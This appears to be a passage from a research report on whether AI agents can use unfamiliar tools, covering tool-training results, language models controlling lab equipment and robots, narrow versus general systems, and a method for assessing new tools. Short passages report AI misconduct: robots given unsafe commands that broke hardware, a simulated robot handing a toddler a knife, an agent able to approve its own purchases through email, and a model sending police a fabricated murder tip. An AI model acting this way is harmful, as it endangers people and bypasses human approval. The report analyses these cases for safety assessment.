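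Accuracy on unseen tools also varied with the number of training examples that involved similar tools. It rose from 82% to 98% as that number grew, then fell to about 84% above 2,500 examples. The researchers suspect that too many similar examples taught the model a narrow pattern. But they did not randomly assign how many similar examples each tool had, so the tools with more than 2,500 may simply have been harder to tell apart.

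### When tool training makes new tools harder

Other models have shown drops like Mistral-7B's fall from 45.3% to 18.3%. Qwen3.5 4B scored 25.7% on AppWorld's easier test after training on ToolAlpaca, an early set of about 3,000 simulated examples, and 20.2% after training on ToolACE, a later synthetic set. It scored 47.5% without either. Szot and colleagues also trained models on Nemotron-Agentic, which has 335,000 examples, and the trained models did worse than the starting models in five of eight comparisons.

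A mismatch between the format a model was trained on and the one it is tested on could explain part of this. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) tested the tool-specialised model watt-tool-8B. It chose tools well, with an F1 of 88.3%, but only 5.5% of its answers matched the required format, which included reasoning steps as well as calls. A model like this has learned one way of calling tools so thoroughly that it keeps using it when the instructions specify another.

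Training can also make a model less willing to try new tools. Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *ToolAnchor*, studied an agent that its developers had trained for research with a fixed set of text tools. They added three tools for working with images and gave it 100 visual questions:

| Average calls per question | Trained research agent | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
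| Web search (old tool) | 24.18 | 5.14 | 7.50 |
| Describe an image (new tool) | 1.84 | 2.37 | 1.88 |
| Find objects in an image (new tool) | 0.37 | 1.68 | 1.43 |
| Crop an image and search with it (new tool) | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.69 |

The research agent used the image describer about as often as the others but neglected the other two new tools and searched the web far more. The researchers call this "behavioral inertia". They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace one step in each of 100 failed attempts at such questions. The agent succeeded 23% of the time when it continued from the replacement step, compared with 11% when it continued from its own. So the agent could sometimes do the task once its usual behavior was interrupted, although the replacement step may also have helped solve it.

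Other results are suggestive but lack a proper comparison. In *ToLeaP* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1-8B trained on more than 16,000 tools made errors over 25% of the time on new tools from the same source. This would show a failure to generalise only if the model made fewer errors on the tools it had trained on. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) found that the general model Qwen3-8B beat four tool-specialised models of similar size on BFCL when none of them were given examples, but the specialised models may have started from weaker models.

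These failures are evidence that practice with tools doesn't automatically produce a general skill. A model can learn habits from its practice tools that don't suit new ones, as the fine-tuned models did when they came to rely on familiar names. But the failures also reflect the particular training sets used, and the Apple results show that a better set can help a great deal.

### Very small training sets

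If tool training mainly brings out an existing skill, a few good examples should be enough. *LIMI* (2025) reports a model that scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of long agent tasks, after training on 78 examples. GLM-4.5, a general model released that year, scored 45.1%. The LIMI model also scored 53.7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on 10,000 examples.

The 78 examples can't have taught the model much about individual tools, so the result fits well with the idea that they brought out a skill it already had. The result doesn't show where that skill came from, because a few examples could just as easily bring out what a model had learned from earlier tool training as from pretraining. AgencyBench also doesn't test whether the tools are new to the model.

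The amount of data was a poor measure of tool training in both *ToLeaP* and the Apple team's work. *ToLeaP* reports that Llama 3.1-8B improved by only 5% when trained on 100 times more data than the ToolACE set contains. That data combined 33 datasets, some of which seem to have hurt performance. The Apple team's models kept improving as their data grew, perhaps because all of it used one format and passed the same checks.

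Elicitation is the best single explanation of these results, but probably not a complete one. Pretrained models can already do many of the tasks occasionally, and post-training makes them do so far more reliably. Varied practice also seems to add some ability in small models. How much it adds in the largest models is unknown, because none of these experiments trained a leading model.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

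A decisive experiment would vary the breadth of pretraining and the breadth of tool training independently. Researchers would pretrain several models of the same size on the same amount of text, using a broad corpus for some and a narrow one for the others. The narrow corpus could be fiction and conversation, without manuals, code or science. It would still have to teach ordinary English, because otherwise a model could fail just because it can't read a tool's description. Both corpora would have to exclude recorded tool calls.

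Each pretrained model would then get either no tool training, training on many tasks with a few tools, or training on the same number of tasks with many tools. Constrained output could keep the models without tool training from scoring zero merely because they format calls badly. The test would use tools with random names and unusual rules, and some tasks would need outside knowledge, such as what frost does to seedlings.

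If *Y* is the share of new-tool tasks a model completes, the most informative number is

*I* = [*Y*(broad, many tools) − *Y*(broad, none)] − [*Y*(narrow, many tools) − *Y*(narrow, none)]

*I* measures how much more a broadly pretrained model gains from tool training than a narrowly pretrained one. If models learn the skill in pretraining, both gains will be small, and the broad model will be well ahead even without tool training. If they learn it in tool training, both gains will be large and *I* will be near zero. If tool training helps models use a skill they learned in pretraining, only the broad model will gain much, so *I* will be large.

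A large *I* could also mean that broad knowledge makes it easier to learn a new skill from practice. The models trained on only a few tools help separate these cases. If they do nearly as well as the models trained on many, the training probably brought out a skill the model already had. The researchers should also run each task many times, as Oh and colleagues did, to see whether training makes new tasks possible or only makes success more frequent.

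Pretraining many models from scratch is expensive, but two smaller experiments would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of training on other tools. Apple's researchers could train Qwen3.5-4B-Base on their existing tasks and compare it with the post-trained version they used. Another team could remove everything about plants from one small model's pretraining text, give it the same tool training as an unaltered model, and ask both to run the greenhouse on a frosty night.

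## Laboratory equipment and robots operated through text

The greenhouse agent already operates a physical device, because every successful call to `set_vent` runs a motor. But it only sends a zone, an angle and a duration, and the vent controller runs the motor and enforces the wind limit. Language models that operate laboratory instruments and robots nearly always have similar help. To judge whether their skill with software extends to hardware, an assessor has to separate what the model did from what the controllers, safety limits and operators did.

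### Coscientist

Coscientist, an early system, carried out chemical reactions requested in plain language. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built it around GPT-4, which could search the internet and equipment manuals, run code and send commands to instruments. The team tested the system's parts separately before combining them, according to NSF's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner*.

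In its most complex task, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon atoms, using a liquid-handling robot and a device that heats and shakes the samples:

1. It read about the reactions on Wikipedia and in academic papers, as ChemistryViews reports, and designed a procedure.
2. It wrote a Python program for the robot.
3. The program failed because it called a function of the heater-shaker by the wrong name.
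4. Coscientist searched the manual. The search software had turned each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and it returned the passages closest to the query.
5. Coscientist corrected the program, which then ran. A chemical analysis found both of the intended products.

GPT-4's training text probably included material about the robot's Python interface, which was public. Nearly all of that text dates from before October 2021, and the manufacturer released the heater-shaker attachment in 2022. A wrong function name is an expected mistake from a model trained on text about the robot but not the attachment, and the manual was enough to fix it.

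People still moved the sample plates by hand, and two successful reactions are too few to estimate a success rate. In a smaller test, GPT-4 wrote a valid command for a remote commercial laboratory to analyse a caffeine sample. The laboratory ran it, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, a problem that no one could have detected from the command.

### Instruments with drivers written for agents

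Laboratories usually need weeks or months to connect their instruments because most devices can't communicate with each other. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets agents operate devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* explains that each device has a driver with basic commands for reading and writing values. A separate file, generated from plain-language labels, contains the safety limits. Most MCP tool descriptions leave out such limits, so an agent using the standard should start with better information than usual.

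The standard's four published pilots included relocking a laser at the quantum-computing company QuEra and dealing with six deliberately induced faults at Carnegie Mellon University. In all four, the agent had to write a script that then runs without it. People can check the script before relying on it, but a fixed script can't handle a problem that nobody anticipated. The pilots took place at partner laboratories that already had drivers, so they are weak evidence of what an agent could do with an instrument that nobody had prepared.

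Researchers sometimes had to intervene because Claude mistook a physical problem for a software one, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions*. This mistake is easy to make through a text interface, where a blocked tube and a programming bug can produce the same error message. The standard also doesn't work with devices that have no programming interface.

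Programs written in advance can work well on robots too. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that a two-armed robot with three cameras attempted eight tasks, 30 times each, using programs developed with Claude. Claude took no part in the trials, so the 92% success rate measures the finished programs and gives little indication of how much work it took to develop them.

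### A robot dog and a Mars rover

Project Fetch, the robot-dog experiment, has an unusually clear human comparison. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little robotics experience formed two random teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. It completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted most of the same tasks alone, three times each. The table covers the four of these tasks that both human teams had completed, except that the code totals cover all the work:

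| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The teams lost much of their time working out how to connect to the robot dog. Some incorrect information online misled the team without Claude into rejecting the easiest of several methods, and the organisers eventually gave that team a hint. Ilie and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 quickly found the best method. The dog came with software for walking, so the model never had to control the dog's legs.

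Nobody could program the robot dog to bring back the ball during the first experiment, though people did it manually with the manufacturer's controller after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. The task was therefore possible through code, so the robot's limitations don't explain Opus 4.7's failure.

On Mars, Claude had the narrower job of planning the route, which it wrote in ten-metre segments from orbital images and slope data. It then criticised and revised its own work. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables. The rover's own software did the steering, and JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover choosing between possible paths as it drove.

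The engineers made only minor changes to Claude's route. Ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers planned that stretch more precisely. Sand can trap a rover, as it did in 2009 when Spirit got stuck and never moved again. According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that Claude will halve their planning time, though this forecast does not come from a side-by-side trial. Route planning also suits a language model because speed hardly matters, since a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars and nobody can steer the rover live.

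### How much depends on the interface

How well a model operates a robot can depend on how it controls the robot. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several general models at different levels of control in *Claude plays robotics*. No model could get a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor, whether it controlled the joints directly or wrote code to do so. With code, the best models kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds, about the length of the test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks when the four-legged robot had a ready-made walking controller and the model chose only its speed and direction.

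The models still did badly when they directed a robot arm's movements themselves, even though an arm doesn't have to balance. They completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove.

GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did much better on a different benchmark. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model received images from three cameras and moved the arms with one tool, `move_eef`, by specifying a position, an angle and a gripper opening. Ordinary planning software calculated the joint movements. The model also received operating advice and a description of each task, but no sequence of actions to follow. It completed 22.48% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 purpose-trained systems on the benchmark's public list. GPT-5.5 completed 0.88% with the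 same software, so the software alone can't explain Astra's result.

Better software raised Astra's score a good deal further. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, improved it step by step on 111 RoboDojo episodes without changing the model. RoboDojo gives partial credit, so these scores are not success rates:

| Software, with each change added to the ones above | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
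| Original version | 29.7 |
| Keeps every image from the episode | 34.7 |
| Stops each motion after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 |
| Adds readings from the grippers | 39.8 |
| Adds distances estimated from the images | 42.4 |
| Lets the model run code and removes the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 |

The limit on each motion helped because the planning software occasionally made a large, senseless arm movement, and in the original version the model saw nothing until the movement had finished. Wang and colleagues kept the changes that raised the score on these same episodes, so 50.3 is probably a little too high. But an assessor who saw only the original score would have underestimated Astra, much as testers did when they gave it a poor memory in ARC-AGI-3.

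A higher-level interface isn't always better. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes two tests of Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on the harder test, where it guided the arms from camera images, but only 25% of the time on the simpler one, where it chose ready-made motions from written descriptions. The source is a company blog and the two tests differed, so the size of the gap means little, but a short description of a motion may leave out details that determine whether it will work.

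### What text leaves out

Timing is the most obvious problem. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The models they tested could produce only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator between commands, which made the results better than the same models could have achieved on a real robot.

A model can partly avoid this problem by writing a program that sends commands faster than it can. In a small test in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote software that sent positions to a robot's arms 30 times a second and enforced safety stops, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. This works if little changes during those seconds. When Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to pick an object off a moving conveyor, it missed. Opus 4.7 had similar trouble with the beach ball because it had to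 notice the ball going off course and correct the next push.

Force readings are also easy to leave out. In one RoboDojo task, the model closed a gripper on a test tube, requesting an opening of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original software reported 0.24 back, which only repeated the model's command. The added readings showed that the fingers had stopped at 0.44 and were pressing on both sides with about 25 newtons, so the gripper was holding the tube. Without those readings, the model would have had to judge from the images whether the gripper held the tube.

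The model also needs information about where objects are. Adding estimated distances cut the number of times a gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in 42 episodes. The estimates were wrong by tens of centimetres, but they usually showed which objects were nearer. When the model could run code, it calculated positions from the images and the cameras' calibration data. A simulator supplies exact calibration data, but on a real bench someone might knock a camera slightly. The same code would then send the gripper to the wrong place without reporting an error.

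Wear is harder to study because simulated machines don't wear out. A worn gear might open the greenhouse vents to 50 degrees when the agent asks for 60, and the program could still report success. Zhang and colleagues tested a much larger error of this kind by shifting each of the arm's movements an average of 10 centimetres in a random direction. Astra completed three of eight tasks, all of which it had completed without the shifts.

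A correct command can still be dangerous in a particular room. During Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds. The other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the dog and switch it off. People made this mistake, but a model with information about the walking command and not the room could easily make it too.

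Failures like these can damage equipment. Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands. Some of the commands broke hardware, but nobody was hurt. Astra seemed to them more reliable at understanding the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

A model's good answers about a physical situation also don't reliably predict what it will do in that situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given text descriptions of the situations. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often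 such failures would happen in a home.

### Which cases count as zero-shot use

Most of these models worked without demonstrations, but several had other preparation:

| Case | What the model had | Zero-shot use? |
|---|---|---|
| Coscientist's heater-shaker | A searchable manual | Probably, though it needed a second attempt |
| Project Fetch, Claude alone | A commercial robot with plenty of material online | Uncertain, because the dog may have been familiar |
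| Mars rover | Data and experience from years of driving | No |
| Laboratory pilots | Drivers and safety limits prepared for agents | Uncertain |
| Astra on RoboDojo | A tool description, operating advice and a description of each task | Yes, unless OpenAI had trained it on similar robots |
| Simulated humanoid | Five practice episodes per task | No |

The last row refers to Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model practised a task five times, kept the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, but even after practice, no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine.

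RoboDojo is the strongest evidence that a general model can operate a robot from a description, but it does not show where the skill came from. Although Zhang and colleagues did not train Astra for the test, its improvement over GPT-5.5, from 0.88% to 22.48%, could come from better general vision and reasoning or from practice with robots during OpenAI's post-training.

Berman and colleagues included a pinball-like game they had invented, so the task was certainly new. On this game and a pole-balancing task, newer models did little better than older ones on the first attempt, apart from Mythos Preview at pole-balancing. They improved much more on later attempts. At least on simple control problems, much of the recent progress seems to be in learning from trials, which is harder to do safely with real equipment.

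In a test much like reversing the angles of the greenhouse vents, Zhang and colleagues flipped the directions of the robot's coordinates and changed the permitted ranges in the tool description to match, but did not explain the change. Astra completed four of eight tasks, compared with all eight under the normal coordinates. In one successful run, it wrote that it had confused forward and backward, and it corrected its later moves, though a real robot might have hit something before the correction.

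## What a specialised system can do with the same tool

A thermostat can open and close greenhouse vents for years with no information about plants. A narrow system can therefore operate a vent perfectly well, if an engineer has wired it to the motor and chosen the temperature. The safety claim concerns tools that nobody prepared the system to use. To exploit one of those for a purpose, a system has to meet four conditions:

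1. It can address the tool, meaning that at least one of its possible outputs makes the tool do something.
2. It can find out how the tool works.
3. It can predict what using the tool will change.
4. It has a task or goal that the change would serve.

A system that fails one of these conditions might still trigger the tool by accident. A system can also meet the second and third by trial and error instead of prior knowledge, which matters for some of the exceptions below.

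### A chess network and a roof vent

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move. Suppose the grower installs it on the greenhouse computer and saves the description of `set_vent` in the same folder.

The network can't send a command to the vent. Its last stage, the output layer, is a list of numbered slots. Engineers set the number of slots and the meaning of each before training, and no sequence of slots can produce an action that none of them covers. AlphaZero's chess network, for example, has 4,672 slots, each for one type of move from one square. Separate software looks up the chosen slot and moves the piece.

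In the simplest kind of output layer, the network first condenses its input into a list of numbers, *v*. Each slot *i* has its own weights, *wᵢ*, which training has adjusted, and the network uses them to calculate a score and then a probability:

*zᵢ* = *wᵢ* · *v*

*p*(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*), summing over all the slots *j*

The probabilities of the existing slots add up to 1, which leaves none for opening a vent. An engineer could add another slot and connect it to the motor, but its weights would start out arbitrary, so the network would open the vents at arbitrary points in a chess game.

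The network also fails the other three conditions. It accepts only board positions as input, so it can't read the description. It can estimate who will win from a given position, but it has no information about air or temperature. (Being able to address something isn't enough to exploit it. Some chess moves unsettle human opponents, and AlphaZero can make those moves, but it can't pick them for that reason because it has no information about people.)

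Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, base their argument on a system's goal, which they call "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. AlphaZero's goal is to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position, which is not very productive. They point out that if the goal were to win chess matches, a system with enough knowledge of the world would have a reason to persuade people to play against it. AlphaZero has no such reason, and on this view even complete knowledge of horticulture would not lead it to open a vent, because doing so would not help to arrange the pieces.

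### A language-model agent and the same vent

Now the grower gives the description to a language-model agent. As in the earlier walk-through, the agent can address the vent by writing a call, and can learn how the vent works from the description and error messages. It can also predict the effects from what it has read about frost and seedlings, though this is probably the least reliable of the four, for the reasons seen in the robot tests.

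The agent gets its goal from the grower. The request "Keep the seedlings alive tonight" does not mention vents, but closing them would help. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, a request like this is highly productive, and users can supply a new one in every conversation. An agent can therefore find a use for a tool that nobody mentioned without having hidden goals. The next section covers whether agents take actions that nobody wanted.

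### Specialised systems that use manuals

Some narrow systems do better than the chess network. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that plays the strategy game Civilization II with the help of the official manual. The manual's advice includes building cities on plains or grassland with a river. The program had to learn that "river" refers to certain squares on the map.

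The system had no broad pretraining. It started with a standard grammar parser and could match words in the manual with labels in the game, but only about 3% of the manual's words matched a label. It learned everything else while playing. At each step, it ran 500 short simulated games and used the scores to adjust which sentences it treated as relevant and how it connected their words to the game.

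The table shows how often the program and two variants beat the game's built-in opponent within 100 steps, over 200 games each:

| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| With the manual | 53.7% |
| With the manual's words in random order | 40.3% |
| Similar network without text | 26.1% |

The program won 65.4% of full-length games with the manual, compared with 31.5% for the network without text. The scrambled manual is a useful control because it removed the advice but kept the network the same size. In the short games, about half of the gain remained with the scrambled manual, so that half apparently came from the larger network. The other half, about 13 percentage points, came from the manual's content.

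So a system can learn from documentation without broad pretraining, at least in a game. But the text only helped the program choose among moves the game already offered. A chapter on greenhouse vents would not have given it a way to open one. The program also depended on simulations, where it made about 180,000 decisions for every step of the real game. The grower has no simulation of the greenhouse that could run that fast.

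### Specialised systems that accept new actions

A network can work without fixed slots for its tools. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to solve physics puzzles by placing tools that steer a ball towards a target. They used about half of their 2,111 tools for training. For every tool, whether or not it was used in training, they supplied recordings of a test ball hitting it from different directions.

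One part of the system condensed each tool's recordings into a short list of numbers, *cᵢ*. Another part calculated a score from that list and the current state of the puzzle, *s*:

*zᵢ* = *f*(*cᵢ*, *s*)

The system scores every tool with the same function *f*, so a new tool needs recordings but no new weights. With a fixed output layer, each action has its own weights, which training has to set. Without further training, the system could use tools it had never seen, but its results got gradually worse as the new tools became less like the old ones. In one experiment, trampolines and cannons appeared only in training, and fans and conveyor belts only in testing. The drop was larger than usual, but the system still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles.

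This is an exception to the claim that narrow systems can't use unfamiliar tools, but a limited one, because every tool in the collection does the same kind of job. A roof vent doesn't push a ball, so no recording in the right format could describe it. The system's only goal is to get the ball to the target, and the researchers collected the recordings themselves. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) aims to use fewer recordings per action and describes the area as relatively underexplored.

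An engineer can also retrain a narrow system. Jain and colleagues took a network with fixed slots, replaced its final layer to suit a new set of tools and continued training. It needed more than a million steps to match what the flexible system achieved with no retraining. A network trained from scratch needed about three million.

A simulator can run a million steps quickly. In a real greenhouse, with one vent movement every ten minutes, they would take 19 years. The puzzle figures may not carry over to greenhouses, and a vent with three inputs could well be easier to learn. Even so, with steps this slow, a narrow system is unlikely to learn to use a real actuator by experiment unless somebody prepares it for that tool by building a simulator, adding the output and defining the reward.

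### Who argues from narrowness, and who disagrees

The engineer Eric Drexler has developed the idea of safety through specialisation in the most detail. He proposed an early version in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), based on "knowledge metering", or controlling the information that a system receives. A system could become superhuman at proving theorems or designing aircraft while its developers withheld anything about language or politics. Drexler listed fixed interfaces as a further safeguard, so that the system would receive tasks and return results only in the notation of its field, such as mathematical expressions.

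Of these safeguards, knowledge metering makes it hard for a system to find out how a tool works or predict what it will change, while a fixed interface prevents the system from calling the tool at all.

Four years later, Drexler (2019) put more weight on the task, writing in *Reframing Superintelligence* that "bounding task focus does not require bounding world knowledge". A perfect machine translator, for example, would need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, yet it would only turn one piece of text into another. Drexler thinks that limiting knowledge can still help, but that some tasks don't permit it. This contradicts the simple version of the safety claim, in which broad knowledge is itself the danger. But Drexler also warns that the same understanding could create enormous risks if a company applied it to unconstrained profit-seeking.

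In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubts that AI services would stay specialised. He observes that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most of their tasks. If many services need similar abilities, combining them in one system will probably be more efficient, particularly if that system can pick up new tasks without retraining. He argues that splitting the work among weak services doesn't avoid the problem, because "the less powerful each service is, the harder it is to combine them" and still compete with a unified agent.

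Events have favoured Ngo on this point. In the update *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler acknowledges that he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model now translates, summarises and writes code. General agents also seem easier to build than he had thought. But he still sees no persuasive argument for building powerful unified agents, and notes that developers can use training and prompts to keep a general model on one task. He calls the resulting focus "flawed, but bounded".

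Ngo's 2020 *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* disputes their claim that a system can derive new goals only from goals it already has, so a specialised system will stay specialised however much it learns. Ngo objects that training also creates goals. A network has no goals before it learns the video game StarCraft, and training changes its weights until it plays to win. If the training environment is complex enough, the same process could produce a general agent.

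More computation on chess will not give AlphaZero the goal of running a greenhouse. Its developers could train a network for that purpose, though, and DeepMind did use the same training method for Go and shogi, with a separate network for each game. Because narrowness is a property of the trained network, an assessor who relies on it has to check again whenever someone retrains the system.

A commenter on Ngo's reply raises a problem that matters more for language models, which may learn to act like goal-seeking agents because doing so helps them predict text written by people, who pursue goals. Jebari and Lundborg allow that developers could build a general agent while believing it is specialised. They consider this unlikely but give no argument for that. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes a machine with the goal of producing pig iron, which seems harmless only because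 it knows so little. A language-model agent with an open-ended request is closer to that machine than to AlphaZero, so their reassurance doesn't extend to it.

### Is it only the text interface?

The chess network has fixed outputs and little knowledge, while the language-model agent writes text and was trained on a great deal of it. A sceptic could say that the difference in outputs alone explains why the two differ in what they can do with the tool.

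The sceptic is right about the first condition, since even a language model with little broad knowledge could write `set_vent`. The flexible puzzle system also did well on new tools without any broad knowledge.

But the interface can't supply facts that the tool's description leaves out, such as what frost does to seedlings. The interface may be enough when the description covers everything relevant, but knowledge matters more as the description omits more.

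The robot tests offer some evidence that performance depends on more than access to the tool. On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra beat purpose-trained systems that controlled the same robot. But it also had written operating advice and almost certainly a much larger network, so the result can't be credited to broad knowledge alone.

### Narrow language models and broad models without tools

A text interface doesn't make a system general. In the Beijing experiments, the fine-tuned model could have written the right call, but it kept calling the forbidden ticket tool because it had been trained to use it. An assessor who classes every language model as "general" will overrate models like this one.

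Drexler's translator is narrow in another way. It fails only the fourth condition, because translating is its whole task. It has broad knowledge and produces text, so if software executed its output, it could in principle open a vent by translating a sentence that contained a valid call. The restriction to translating is fairly solid for a system trained only on translation, but weaker for a general model instructed to translate, since another instruction could replace the first. Drexler similarly writes in his update that, depending on the prompt, a language model may pursue a bounded goal or propose a plan for world conquest.

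A broad model without useful actuators can do little directly, though it can still advise the grower to open the vents. Drexler noted in 2019 that systems which only answer questions still affect the world through people who act on the answers, so it can be hard to distinguish an adviser from an agent. The grower is at least a slow check on bad advice, and an automatic connection removes that check.

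The four conditions also don't measure how much harm a tool could do. An agent that meets all of them for `set_vent` and has no other tools can ruin some orchids. A narrow trading program that meets them only for the stock orders it was built to place could lose far more money.

### Joining a narrow system to a language model

A specialised system can also serve as a tool for a language-model agent. Suppose the grower buys a forecasting network that takes in weather readings and outputs only tonight's lowest temperature. The network can't send commands to the vents or read about them, so the grower lists it as a tool for the agent. The agent calls it, gets a temperature low enough for frost and closes the vents.

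The agent supplies the access, the reading and the goal. The forecaster improves the prediction, but its own abilities are no broader than before. Together they can run the greenhouse better than either could alone. They could also do more damage if the goal were bad, because the agent could use the forecast to choose the night when open vents would harm the plants most.

Drexler and Ngo both anticipated this. Drexler warned in 2015 that safe components could form a risky system, and suggested fixing the format of messages between components and keeping no memory from one task to the next. Ngo argued in 2019 that whatever combines the specialised systems would need a broad understanding of the world, and could use them to pursue its own goals if it had any. Language-model agents now routinely combine such systems. The description "it's only a forecasting model" therefore covers one component,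 and an assessor has to apply the four conditions to everything connected to it.

### A comparison that would separate interface from knowledge

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need four systems that differ only in breadth of training and type of output:

| | Fixed outputs | Outputs scored from a description |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow training** | A controller trained only on the greenhouse's lamps and heating | A controller that reads a coded description of each device |
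| **Broad pretraining** | A language model with one output per device instead of words | A language model that reads the same descriptions |

All four systems would first practise the same tasks with the lamps and heating, and the researchers would then add the vents. Each system with fixed outputs would get a spare output, because without one it would score zero whatever it knew. The descriptions would use a simple code for units, limits and effects, so that the narrow controller would not fail just because it can't read English.

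The best measure would be the number of trials each system needs before it handles the vents well. If the interface explains the difference, both systems that read descriptions should need few trials, and broad pretraining should add little. If knowledge explains it, both broadly pretrained systems should learn faster than their narrow counterparts, including the one with fixed outputs. As in the pretraining experiment proposed earlier, some tasks should depend on facts that the description leaves out.

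None of the experiments described here covers the whole table. Jain and colleagues covered much of the top row. Their version with fixed outputs, which used the same recordings to swap each familiar tool for the most similar new one, did well in training but poorly on new tools. The interface therefore matters when knowledge is held roughly constant. Branavan and colleagues varied the information and kept the moves the same, but their information was a single manual, which is hardly broad knowledge.

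The system in the bottom left of the table would not be hard to build. Engineers have long turned language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer with one that chooses among a few fixed categories, and one of those categories could be an action such as "open the seedling vents".

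## Assessing a tool before giving it to a deployed model

Suppose the greenhouse agent already controls the vents, reads a weather forecast and uses the grower's email account. The grower now wants to add `order_supplies`, a tool from a garden wholesaler. Its description says only "Reorders compost when stocks run low." The model's developer has probably never heard of this tool, so the grower has to assess it. There are six steps:

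1. List everything the tool can change, whatever its description says.
2. List what it makes possible in combination with the tools the agent already has.
3. Test it in an isolated copy of the system, with good documentation and the strongest model that may use it.
4. Check the test runs for uses that nobody requested, as well as for success.
5. Set permissions that software enforces.
6. Repeat the assessment when the model or a tool changes.

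### What the tool can change

The description does not limit what the wholesaler's server accepts. The inputs are a better guide:

| Input | Intended use | What it also permits |
|---|---|---|
| `item` | Compost | Anything in the catalogue, including heaters and weedkiller |
| `quantity` | A few bags | A lorryload, charged to the grower's card |
| `address` | The greenhouse | Any address |
| `note` | "Leave it by the gate" | A message to the wholesaler's staff |

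An agent chooses tool calls that serve its current request, which may not be what the tool's maker had in mind. If a grower asks it to keep seedlings alive on a freezing night, it may well order a heater. The grower might be pleased with one heater but less pleased if the agent ordered six.

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey et al., 2023) defines a system's "affordances" as its resources and opportunities for influencing the world. The paper distinguishes between what a system can do with its present affordances, what it could do by using them to get more, and what it could do with any affordances at all. The ordering tool adds to the agent's present affordances.

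### What it allows with other tools

The wholesaler emails a confirmation code for any order above £200, so that a person has to approve it. But the agent can both place orders and read the grower's email, so it can approve its own large orders, which it could not do with either tool alone.

In symbols, let *C*(*A*) be the set of outcomes that a model can bring about with affordances *A*. Adding a tool *t* gives

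*C*(*A* ∪ {*t*}) ⊇ *C*(*A*) ∪ *C*({*t*})

The large order is in the set on the left but in neither set on the right, so an assessor who tests each tool separately will miss it.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has 30 tools, a new tool can be combined with one of them in 30 ways and with two of them in 435. It makes sense to start with tools that read messages or passwords, spend money or contact people, and with general tools such as a browser or command line, because these give the agent ways to act that aren't on any list of tools.

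### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages had a tip form. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website gave no description of the killer.

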